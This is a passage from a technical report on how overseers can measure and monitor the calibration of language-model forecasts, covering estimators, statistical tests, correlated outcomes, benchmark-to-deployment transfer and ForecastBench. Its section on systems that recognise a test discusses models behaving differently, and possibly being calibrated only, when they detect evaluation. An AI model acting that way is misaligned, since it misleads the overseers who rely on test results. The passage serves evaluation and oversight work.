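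Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated outputs that resembled those of real image classifiers and found that the bias in measured calibration error grew as the true error shrank. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a squared version of ECE and shows that it also depends on accuracy, falling as accuracy rises for models that are right at least half the time. A system's ECE can therefore rise when the system becomes less accurate, even if its calibration hasn't changed.

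Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors, because overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) tested an image classifier on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, its calibration error (again in a squared version) appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

Bin placement matters too. Equal-width bins cut the scale at fixed points, so if most forecasts are confident, nearly all land in the top bin and the others hold a handful each. Equal-count bins put the same number of forecasts in each, and Roelofs and colleagues found that this consistently produced less bias. Language models complicate this because they repeat a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, was mostly 90, 95 or 100, and that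 its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. For a system like that, making each stated value its own group is simpler.

Several estimators try to remove the bias. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues take from meteorology, works on the squared gap and subtracts what chance should have contributed:

$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left[(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 - \frac{\bar{o}_k(1-\bar{o}_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

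If a group is calibrated, the two terms are equal on average, so the estimate averages zero and is sometimes negative. For June it is 0.0085, whose square root is 0.092, slightly less than the raw gap of 0.10. Roelofs and colleagues instead propose a "sweep", which keeps adding equal-count bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. In their tests, the sweep did better than the debiased estimator on realistic, imperfect models but worse on perfectly calibrated ones. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for language models.

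Smoothed ECE replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby forecasts. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models' confidence, reports smoothed ECE because its value doesn't jump when a forecast crosses a bin edge. But smoothing doesn't always make the estimate more reliable. Roelofs and colleagues tested a different kernel-based method, which had the least bias of any method they tested on perfectly calibrated models but by far the most on realistic ones.

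An overseer can also leave the bias in the ECE and estimate its size by simulation. The overseer draws a random outcome for each of the system's actual forecasts, using its stated probability, and computes the ECE. Repeating this several thousand times shows the range of ECE values a calibrated system would produce with the same forecasts and bins. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

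No estimator makes up for a lack of data. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, with forecasts spread evenly over the scale, samples of fewer than 500 outcomes reliably revealed only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 outcomes. They measured error as the root mean squared gap, so these figures don't translate directly into ECE. The data requirements are also stricter than the 500 outcomes for a five-point shift, because that calculation covered one kind of error at one stated probability, whereas an ECE test has to detect errors anywhere on the scale.

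### Testing the intercept and slope

If the sample is too small for a reliability diagram, the overseer can test only the calibration intercept and slope. *Calibration* mentions a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise curve, and says it is defensible to report only the intercept and slope when there are fewer. It advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long popular in medicine, which groups patients into risk bands and produces a p-value that doesn't indicate the size or direction of the error.

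Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use a test that covers intercept and slope together. It assumes that the true probability for a forecast of $x$ is

$$g(x) = \frac{\delta x^\gamma}{\delta x^\gamma + (1-x)^\gamma},$$

which multiplies the odds by $\delta$ after raising them to the power $\gamma$. In terms of the earlier regression, $\ln\delta$ is the intercept (fitted together with the slope, not with the slope held at 1) and $\gamma$ is the slope. A calibrated system has $\delta = \gamma = 1$. The test finds the values that make the observed outcomes most probable and compares their log-likelihood $\ell$ with that of the original forecasts:

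$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell(\hat\delta,\hat\gamma) - \ell(1,1)\right].$$

In large batches from a calibrated system, $\Lambda$ exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. For June, $\hat\delta$ is 0.51, $\hat\gamma$ is 1.10 and $\Lambda$ is 13.0, with a p-value of 0.0015. Franck and colleagues applied the test to a neural network that sorted 10,000 pictures into vehicles and animals. Its slope was 0.17, with a p-value below 0.0001. Their formula adjusted a stated 99% chance of a vehicle to about 66%.

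The simple count of events gave stronger evidence about June (a p-value of 0.0004) because June's error was almost entirely in the average forecast, which is all that test measures. But it would miss forecasts that are too extreme yet right on average. Choosing the test after seeing the data would not solve this, because it makes false alarms more likely. For example, testing ten bins separately at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of finding at least one "miscalibrated" bin in a perfectly calibrated system.

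A low p-value also doesn't mean the error is large. With 20,000 forecasts at 80%, an error of one percentage point is easy to detect but may not matter to users. The estimated size of the error, with its interval, is more useful than the test result.

### Confident misses

A few errors can be informative if the system was nearly certain. Out of 50 calibrated forecasts at 99%, an average of half a forecast fails. The probability of at least three failures is

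$$1 - 0.99^{50} - 50(0.01)(0.99^{49}) - 1225(0.01^2)(0.99^{48}) \approx 0.014 .$$

For comparison, 50 forecasts at 80% should produce ten failures, and a calibrated system would have 13 or more about 19% of the time.

| Failures in 50 forecasts at 99% | Probability if 99% come true | Probability if only 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39% | 99% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 97% |
| At least 3 | 1.4% | 89% |
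| At least 4 | 0.2% | 75% |

These figures have to come from the exact binomial formula. Three failures put the observed frequency 3.6 standard errors below 99%, and the normal approximation gives this a probability of about 0.02%, which is about seventy times too small.

Confirming a 99% forecast is much harder than refuting it. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

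The overseer should check how the misses were scored before attributing them to miscalibration. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that an automated search tool resolved. If 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the chance of seeing at least three apparent failures in those 50 forecasts rises from 1.4% to 18%. Both figures assume that the overseer chose the 50 forecasts in advance. Someone who searches a long record for the worst stretch of 50 will often find three failures by chance.

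The Brier score and the logarithmic score penalize such misses differently. In a month of 200 forecasts, one failure at 99% adds 0.005 to the average Brier score and 0.023 to the average logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the Brier contribution would still be 0.005, but the logarithmic one would double to 0.046. Since the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and language models sometimes output 100%, evaluators have to cap the forecasts, and the choice of cap can determine the result. Before averaging, a failure at 100% adds a penalty of 6.9 with a cap of 99.9% and 13.8 with a cap of 99.9999%.

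### Harder questions

Both scores can also get worse because the questions get harder. A calibrated forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$. If a system goes from questions it can answer with 90% confidence to questions it can answer with only 60% confidence, its expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and its expected logarithmic score from 0.33 to 0.67, even if it stays perfectly calibrated.

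In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven language models the same 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold, with a briefing on each. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%, though they caution that seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely. On two other sets of questions, the models' share rose to 3.2% and 7.5%, but the questions' share was still much larger. A change in a monthly Brier score may therefore reflect that month's questions more than a change in the system.

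One remedy is to adjust each score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes how ForecastBench does this for its data-based questions, using the scores of all the forecasting methods on the benchmark to estimate difficulty. Most overseers have only one system, so they can instead compare its Brier score with the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the score expected if its forecasts are calibrated. If 80% and 20% forecasts come true two thirds and one third of the time, the actual score is 0.24 and the expected score is 0.16, a difference that harder questions can't explain. This check is good at finding overconfidence but can miss forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. June would pass it, for example, because both scores are 0.16.

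ECE can mislead in the opposite direction by improving when forecasts become vaguer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of obtaining confidence from language models on 842 questions. The models' verbal confidence had a lower ECE than a measure the paper calls behavioural consensus, largely because verbal confidence stayed near the base rate. Behavioural consensus had about twice the resolution and the best Brier score, 0.147.

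### Correlated outcomes

All these calculations assume that outcomes are independent. Suppose a system makes 50 forecasts about government policy, each at 60%, and all of them depend on who wins an election. One candidate has a 60% chance of winning and would adopt all 50 policies, while the other would adopt none. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the observed frequency will be either 100% or 0%. The ordinary standard error is 7 points, so the test will show overwhelming evidence of miscalibration whoever wins, even though there was in effect only one outcome.

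The same problem affects an example that Paleka and colleagues use to argue that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. A forecaster gives five of 100 cardinals a 10% chance each of becoming pope and the rest about 0.5% each. One of the five is elected, so the 10% forecasts came true 20% of the time, and the forecaster looks worse calibrated than one who gave every cardinal 1%. But only one of the five could win, and the forecaster's estimates implied a 50% chance that one of them would. The result is therefore unsurprising, and a single conclave can't show that either forecaster is badly calibrated.

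The dependence is usually partial. If forecasts come in groups of $m$ and outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the observed frequency increases by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose 200 forecasts at 80% form 20 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 3.7, so the standard error grows from 2.8 to 5.4 points, and the 200 outcomes provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. If 72% come true, the 8-point gap is 1.5 standard errors, compared with 2.8 if the outcomes were treated as independent.

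*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a comparable effect in tests of language models' accuracy. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction changed the standard error by only 10%, so the size of the correction is hard to guess.

Grouped resampling, also called the cluster bootstrap, allows for the correlation without requiring the overseer to know it:

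1. Put forecasts that share a likely cause, such as the same election, company or data feed, into one group. Repeated forecasts of the same event also belong together.
2. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original record, keeping all the forecasts in each group. Some groups will appear twice or more, others not at all.
3. Compute the average gap between outcome and forecast, or the calibration slope, in the new sample.
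4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval.

The method is less suitable for ECE, because resampling adds noise to a measure that noise already inflates. It also needs a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction, which relies on the same idea, still gave intervals too narrow in small samples. The overseer should also define the groups before looking at the misses, since it is easy to think of a common cause for any set of errors afterwards.

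Some causes affect every group. *ForecastBench* (2024) acknowledges that its significance tests treat questions as independent and may overstate the differences between models, though it says its variety of topics should limit the problem. But Paleka and colleagues expect an event like the Covid-19 pandemic to affect virtually every question about the real world, and variety doesn't help against that. They recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single event can influence them all.

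Correlation matters most for confident misses, because there are so few of them. If three failures at 99% all result from one broken data feed, they are closer to one failure than to three. A calibrated system has at least one failure in 50 forecasts at 99% confidence 39% of the time.

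## How far laboratory calibration carries over to deployment

A benchmark with enough questions can measure a system's calibration on those kinds of questions almost exactly. Calibration in ordinary use may still differ because people use the system on other cases and under other conditions, and adding more benchmark questions can't remove that difference.

### What differs between a benchmark and use

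Each difference in this table can shift calibration even if the model itself stays the same.

| Difference | How it can move calibration | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Harder cases usually make confidence too high, easier ones too low | Score a sample of real cases, type by type |
| Base rate | Forecasts run too high if the event is rarer in use, too low if it is commoner | Compare the average forecast with the observed frequency |
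| Settings | Some push probabilities towards 0 and 1; others can act either way | Rerun the same questions with the settings in use |
| Prompts | Either way | Reword the prompt and compare the probabilities |
| Tools | A failed search can leave confidence unsupported; a tool that supplies a good estimate improves it | Run the same questions with and without the tool |
| Time | Stale knowledge usually makes confidence too high | Score the latest cases separately |
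| Stakes | Trained caution lowers confidence; pressure for a clear answer raises it | Mention the consequences in one copy of each question |
| Recognising a test | Calibration may look better in the test than it is in use | Compare test questions with real requests |

An overseer can run some of these checks without knowing outcomes, for example by putting the same 200 forecasting questions to a system with the benchmark's prompt and again with the operator's. If the average forecast moves from 70% to 80%, at most one average can be right, because the events are the same. The same comparison can test the effect of stakes, which is hard to predict because a developer may have trained a model to hedge on medical questions, while an anxious user may press it for a definite answer. The overseer still needs outcomes to tell which version is better calibrated.

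The software around a model also affects the probabilities that reach the user. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that limits every submitted forecast to between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% if the run times out. If searches are slower in use than in testing, more runs will time out and fewer forecasts will exceed 95%. The paper also reports tests of a prompt that makes the model keep a structured summary of its evidence. The tests used the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The summary raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4, so a prompt's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

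### The same confidence on harder questions

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options match common misconceptions.

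Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests, but accuracy varied far more. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 88% of the science questions correctly and 69% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its ECE was 0.04 on the first and 0.21 on the second. If a model reports about the same confidence on every question, it looks calibrated only on tests where its accuracy happens to match that confidence. The larger models had lower ECE because they answered more questions correctly, while their confidence was no lower.

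This matters to anyone who lets a system act alone above some level of confidence. For five of the eleven models, Shen took a confidence threshold set on ARC to keep errors among accepted answers within 20%, and applied it to TruthfulQA. All five exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Shen then repeated the test after correcting the models' confidence separately for each benchmark.

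| Model | Answers accepted | Errors among them | Accepted after correction | Errors after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |

Four of the thresholds let nearly everything through, so the error rate was close to the model's overall error rate on TruthfulQA.

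The correction was *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of each stated confidence by a constant. The best constant for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC's science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated 90% becomes 91% on ARC and 56% on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-12B, the correction brought errors close to the limit but required handing about two thirds of the questions to a human. Llama3.1-8B's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.52). The correction could not help there, because rescaling does not change how answers rank by confidence.

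Different models also needed different corrections. Across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark where temperature scaling could work, using a single constant left an average ECE of 0.157. Fitting one constant per benchmark reduced it only to 0.155, while fitting one for each model on each benchmark reduced it to 0.072. An overseer who uses a correction published for the same task but a different model may therefore gain almost nothing.

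The wording of the prompt mattered less. Shen tried a second wording with three of the models on TruthfulQA, and median confidence stayed between 90% and 95% while accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. The test covered only two wordings and one benchmark, so it doesn't show that wording matters little in general.

Shen also found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions in the version of TruthfulQA used for the study. A model that always chose the first option and claimed to be certain would have scored 100% and appeared perfectly calibrated. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%. An overseer should therefore check what a trivial strategy would score on a benchmark before relying on any result from it.

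### What training does to confidence

The best-known case of a language model losing its calibration is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a subset of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities it assigned to its answers rose from 0.007 to 0.074. That result concerns one old model, and those probabilities can differ from the confidence the model states in words.

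More recent work has measured the effect of particular kinds of training. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Some copies received a reward only for correct answers. Others also received a reward for accurate confidence, which they stated once before reasoning and again after answering. The researchers trained the first estimate to match the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second to match whether that particular answer was right.

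They then tested the models on new mathematics problems and three question sets outside the training domain: GPQA (difficult science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The models answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The table gives the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Test | 7B before | 7B, correctness only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B before | 30B, correctness only | 30B, CALIBER |
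|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Training on correctness alone made calibration worse in all eight comparisons but improved accuracy in seven, so someone who tracked only accuracy would usually have seen an improvement. The 7B model's accuracy on GPQA rose from 36% to 39%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 to 0.61. These figures imply that the model claimed near-certainty on almost every question.

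CALIBER reduced ECE in every domain tested, but in new domains it mostly didn't achieve the low error it reached on mathematics, its training domain. Outside mathematics, the 7B model's ECE was about three to ten times as high, and the 30B model's ranged from almost the same to 18 times as high. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because Finlay and colleagues chose which stage of training to report using the same 1,000 mathematics problems on which they measured the result, which makes the mathematics ECE look lower than it should.

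Their comparison of two versions of the method shows that good calibration in the training domain may not carry over to other domains. In the second version, they swapped the targets for the two confidence estimates. The swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028) but worse on the other three tests, with an ECE of 0.53 on SimpleQA against 0.30. An overseer who chose between the versions by their mathematics results would have picked the one that was worse calibrated on the other tests.

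Low ECE also transfers badly when it comes from near-constant confidence. Another method in the same comparison gave the 30B model an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, but the model's confidence had an AUC of only 0.51 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The model had in effect learned its average score on mathematics. That average was far too high for SimpleQA, where the model's ECE was 0.76.

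A correction fitted after training can fail in the same way. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested corrections that need no answer key. They sampled two responses to each question, recorded whether the answers agreed, and fitted a curve that predicts how often answers agree from the model's token probabilities (the probabilities it gave to the pieces of text it produced).

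On mathematics, the correction curve reduced average ECE from 0.102 to 0.045 when the fitting and test questions came from the same dataset. A curve fitted on one mathematics dataset and used on another raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. Between question-answering datasets, the correction still reduced ECE, from 0.290 to 0.180. It would have been hard to predict that the correction would fail between the mathematics datasets rather than the question-answering ones.

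All of these measurements come from models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the largest current systems may behave differently. The evidence on those systems is thinner. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, the forecasting company Cassi reports that it doesn't recalibrate its forecasts because current language models are already broadly well calibrated, but the post gives no figures for this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with another such company, finds AI forecasting agents close to human performance but sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

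### Changes in settings

An operator can change the numbers a model outputs without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. One way is to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely options. (This uses the same arithmetic as temperature scaling, but operators normally do it to make answers more or less varied.) Another is *quantization*, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

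In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested what happens to conformal prediction when a model's precision or temperature differs between calibration and use. They tried eight small models, four benchmarks and twelve combinations of the two settings. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. It keeps every answer whose probability exceeds a cut-off, which the researchers fit on questions with known answers.

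Changing the temperature can break the guarantee. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 70% and the right one 30%, and the cut-off is 20%, so both answers go into the set. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9. The right answer's probability falls to about 16% and it drops out of the set, even though the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the cut-off was fitted under the same settings the system ran with. When the system ran at a low temperature and low precision but the cut-off was fitted under other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst choice of settings gave 50.8%. The drop was smaller on a test of common-sense questions, where the average was 82.7%, and smaller still on the other two benchmarks. In some cases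 the sets contained the right answer more often than the target rate. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of settings that predicted the size of the error.

The audit measured how often sets of answers contained the right one, not how far a stated "80%" would move. The example's arithmetic also doesn't apply to a confidence that the model writes out in words. But any threshold or correction fitted to a model's internal probabilities faces the same problem, and a provider can change numerical precision to save memory without changing the model's name. For operators who can't learn which settings are in use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest fitting a threshold for each plausible combination and using the most cautious. In their tests this restored 90% coverage in nearly all cases, but the sets were larger and therefore less informative.

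### Live forecasting on ForecastBench

ForecastBench collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so unlike benchmarks with known answers, it can show how a system forecasts future events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the rest, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date, from public data series. ForecastBench compares systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accuracy on such questions.

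Several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values mean only that the tests didn't detect a difference in accuracy. The institute notes that many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

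The human forecasts are the weakest part of the comparison. Superforecasters made them in 2024, on questions the latest systems were never given, so the institute has to adjust both sets of scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports that Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objected that a two-year-old human record is not a fair benchmark for systems that keep improving. The institute had listed the age of the data as a caveat and has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

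Results from another forecasting site, Metaculus, make it plausible that AI forecasters are now as accurate as human ones. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. In summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points (p = 0.935), according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). An AI also won that season's Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

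However, two forecasters can be equally accurate without being equally well calibrated. Suppose one gives half of all events 80% and the other half 20%, and is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.16. A second forecaster says 95% and 5%, but those events happen 82.5% and 17.5% of the time. Its Brier score is also 0.16, because it is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which makes up for its overconfidence. But the events it gives 95% fail to happen three and a half times as often as they should. The two would tie on a leaderboard, but only the first would be safe for someone who acts on the stated probability. The July announcement ranks systems by their scores and gives no calibration curve, intercept or slope.

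The leaderboards also favour short horizons. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, and on a preliminary one after about ten. Dataset questions cover outcomes 7, 30 and 90 days ahead and further, so a system newly listed on the main leaderboard has resolved questions only at 7 and 30 days. The institute's own analysis suggests that early rankings are stable, but rankings could stay the same even if every system became overconfident at longer horizons.

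Another objection is that a system can do well on the market questions by copying the market price, which is supplied with each question and dates from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment noted that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus therefore calculated what a pure copier would score and compared it with the results as of 11 August 2026. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have done significantly better if theirs had been the only result tested. The post has not been peer reviewed, but it describes its method in full and uses the benchmark's public data.

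ForecastBench's own models depended heavily on the market price in experiments that ran them with and without it. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely more than a constant forecast of 50% would score. Even with the price, they fell short of the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it. Bastani and colleagues report a similar dependence in an earlier version of Cassi's system, where a final step compared each forecast with the market and let a model revise it. That step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, when the superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems was 0.017.

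There are reasonable replies to this objection. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. The institute publishes a separate leaderboard without the models that received the prices. Two good independent forecasters would also produce highly correlated forecasts, so a high correlation doesn't prove copying. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that its system beat a baseline of market prices and historical base rates by 3.4 points over 400 past questions, though most of that gain came from the dataset questions and the difference on market questions was not significant.

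Whether a system stays calibrated in deployment depends partly on where its calibration comes from. A system that copies prices from a calibrated market is also calibrated, as long as it has prices to copy. A company that asks whether its own supplier will deliver on time has no market to consult, so the system's good record on market questions is little evidence that its answer will be calibrated. The type of question also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a given party won an election. People who use forecasts to make decisions often need answers to conditional questions.

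Leaderboard scores can also drift when no forecaster has changed. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although all their forecasts dated from July 2024. Dominus traces the fall to how the benchmark calculates the index, which depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder. Anyone comparing a system's index across dates first needs to check whether the pool's difficulty has changed.

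### Systems that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models tested date from early 2025, so current systems may do better.

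A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but there is some evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some settings. Neither study tested whether a model's stated probabilities are better calibrated in a test than in use.

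A good test record is weaker evidence of calibration in deployment if the system may be calibrated only when it recognises a test. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true of a system, and that its 80% forecasts would then come true 65% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. If the system recognises every test, a perfect benchmark result is equally likely whether or not its calibration depends on recognition, so the probability of dependence is still 10% after 10,000 benchmark questions. Outcomes from ordinary use are far more informative. If 40 of 50 real forecasts at 80% come true, that result is about 15 times as likely from a system that is calibrated everywhere as from one that is calibrated only on tests, and the probability of dependence falls to less than 1%.

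When a system can't reliably tell tests from real use, comparing its calibration in the two settings understates how much its behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Suppose its 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 65% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 70% of test questions and mistakes 20% of real requests for tests, those forecasts will come true 75.5% of the time in the test and 68% in use. The observed gap is then 7.5 points instead of 15, so an overseer needs more outcomes to detect it.

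Harder cases or a different prompt can make calibration differ between testing and ordinary use, so a gap doesn't prove that the system recognised it was being tested. The overseer can narrow down the cause by comparing results on test questions and real requests of the same type and difficulty, with the same settings. The cause matters less for deciding whether to rely on the probabilities, since the record from ordinary use is the relevant one whatever the cause.

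### From a benchmark result to a starting estimate

Suppose a manufacturer wants a language model to forecast whether its suppliers will deliver on time. On a public benchmark, the model gave 2,000 events an 80% probability, and 1,600 of them happened. The manufacturer needs to know how often the model's 80% forecasts will come true for its own orders.

The quickest test uses past orders, but they must be later than anything the model could have learned from, because leaked answers can hide overconfidence. If a system's 90% forecasts normally come true 80% of the time, but always come true on the half of the test questions whose answers have leaked, the test will show 90% and the system will look perfectly calibrated. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* guarded against this by choosing questions dated after its models' training data ended, filtering searches by date and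 using a second model to look for leaks. An audit still flagged later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results. The manufacturer should also reserve its latest orders for the test instead of a random sample, since a random split would let it fit prompts and corrections to cases from the same period as the test.

Of 150 forecasts at 80% on such orders, 108 come true, or 72%.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the system forecasts live orders with the real prompt, tools and settings, but nobody sees the forecasts. The requests come from ordinary work, so they contain few signs of a test. However, the trial can't show how managers will respond once they see the forecasts. In this example, 70 of 100 forecasts made with 80% probability come true.

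Together, the two samples give 178 out of 250, or 71%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 76%. The interval should be wider if many orders depend on the same few suppliers. If the benchmark's 80% applied to these orders, 71% would be 3.5 standard errors below the expected result, so the manufacturer should not pool the orders with the benchmark. Pooling them would give 79%, because the benchmark has eight times as many outcomes.

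The manufacturer then lowers the estimate for any difference that the trial did not reproduce. It should not deduct more for harder cases or a different base rate, since the 71% already includes both. But suppose the trial covered only orders due within two months, and managers also want forecasts for six months ahead. If the 80% forecasts on past orders came true eight percentage points less often at six months than at two, a reasonable starting estimate for the longer forecasts is 63%. The range should be wider than for the short forecasts, because the deduction is itself an estimate from a small sample. If the manufacturer does not know whether a difference would make forecasts come true more or less often, as when a provider may change the model's numerical precision, it can widen the range without moving its middle.

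An overseer with no outcomes from the intended setting has to estimate calibration error there from how badly calibration has transferred elsewhere. For the 7B model that Finlay and colleagues trained, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 3 percentage points on mathematics to between 8 and 30 on other subjects. If errors of that size apply and the system is overconfident, answers given with 80% confidence could be correct anywhere from about 50% to 72% of the time. This is a rough guide from one small model, but it suggests that a benchmark result alone can guarantee little. Guarantees also need a lot of data. Using 200 questions per benchmark, Shen looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 20% with 95% confidence, and found one for only three of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, and for none when the limit was 10%.

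## How much weight to give recent errors

As outcomes arrive, a system's own record gradually replaces the starting estimate. The best balance between old and recent outcomes depends on whether calibration drifts steadily, wanders at random or changes all at once.

The *calibration gap* here means the observed frequency minus the stated probability. A forecast of 80% contributes +0.2 if the event happens and −0.8 if it doesn't, and the average of many of these values estimates the gap.

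### The best window under steady drift

The simplest scheme counts the last $n$ outcomes equally and ignores the rest. Suppose the gap moves by $d$ with every outcome. The average outcome in the window is about $n/2$ outcomes old, so the estimate lags behind the present gap by $dn/2$. Chance adds a variance of $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single outcome (0.16 for a forecast at 80%). The expected squared error is therefore about

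$$\frac{d^2n^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{n},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{2s^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the gap moves by one percentage point every 100 outcomes, $d$ is 0.0001 and the best window for 80% forecasts is about 317 outcomes.

| Window | Lag (points) | Chance error (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
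| 100 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
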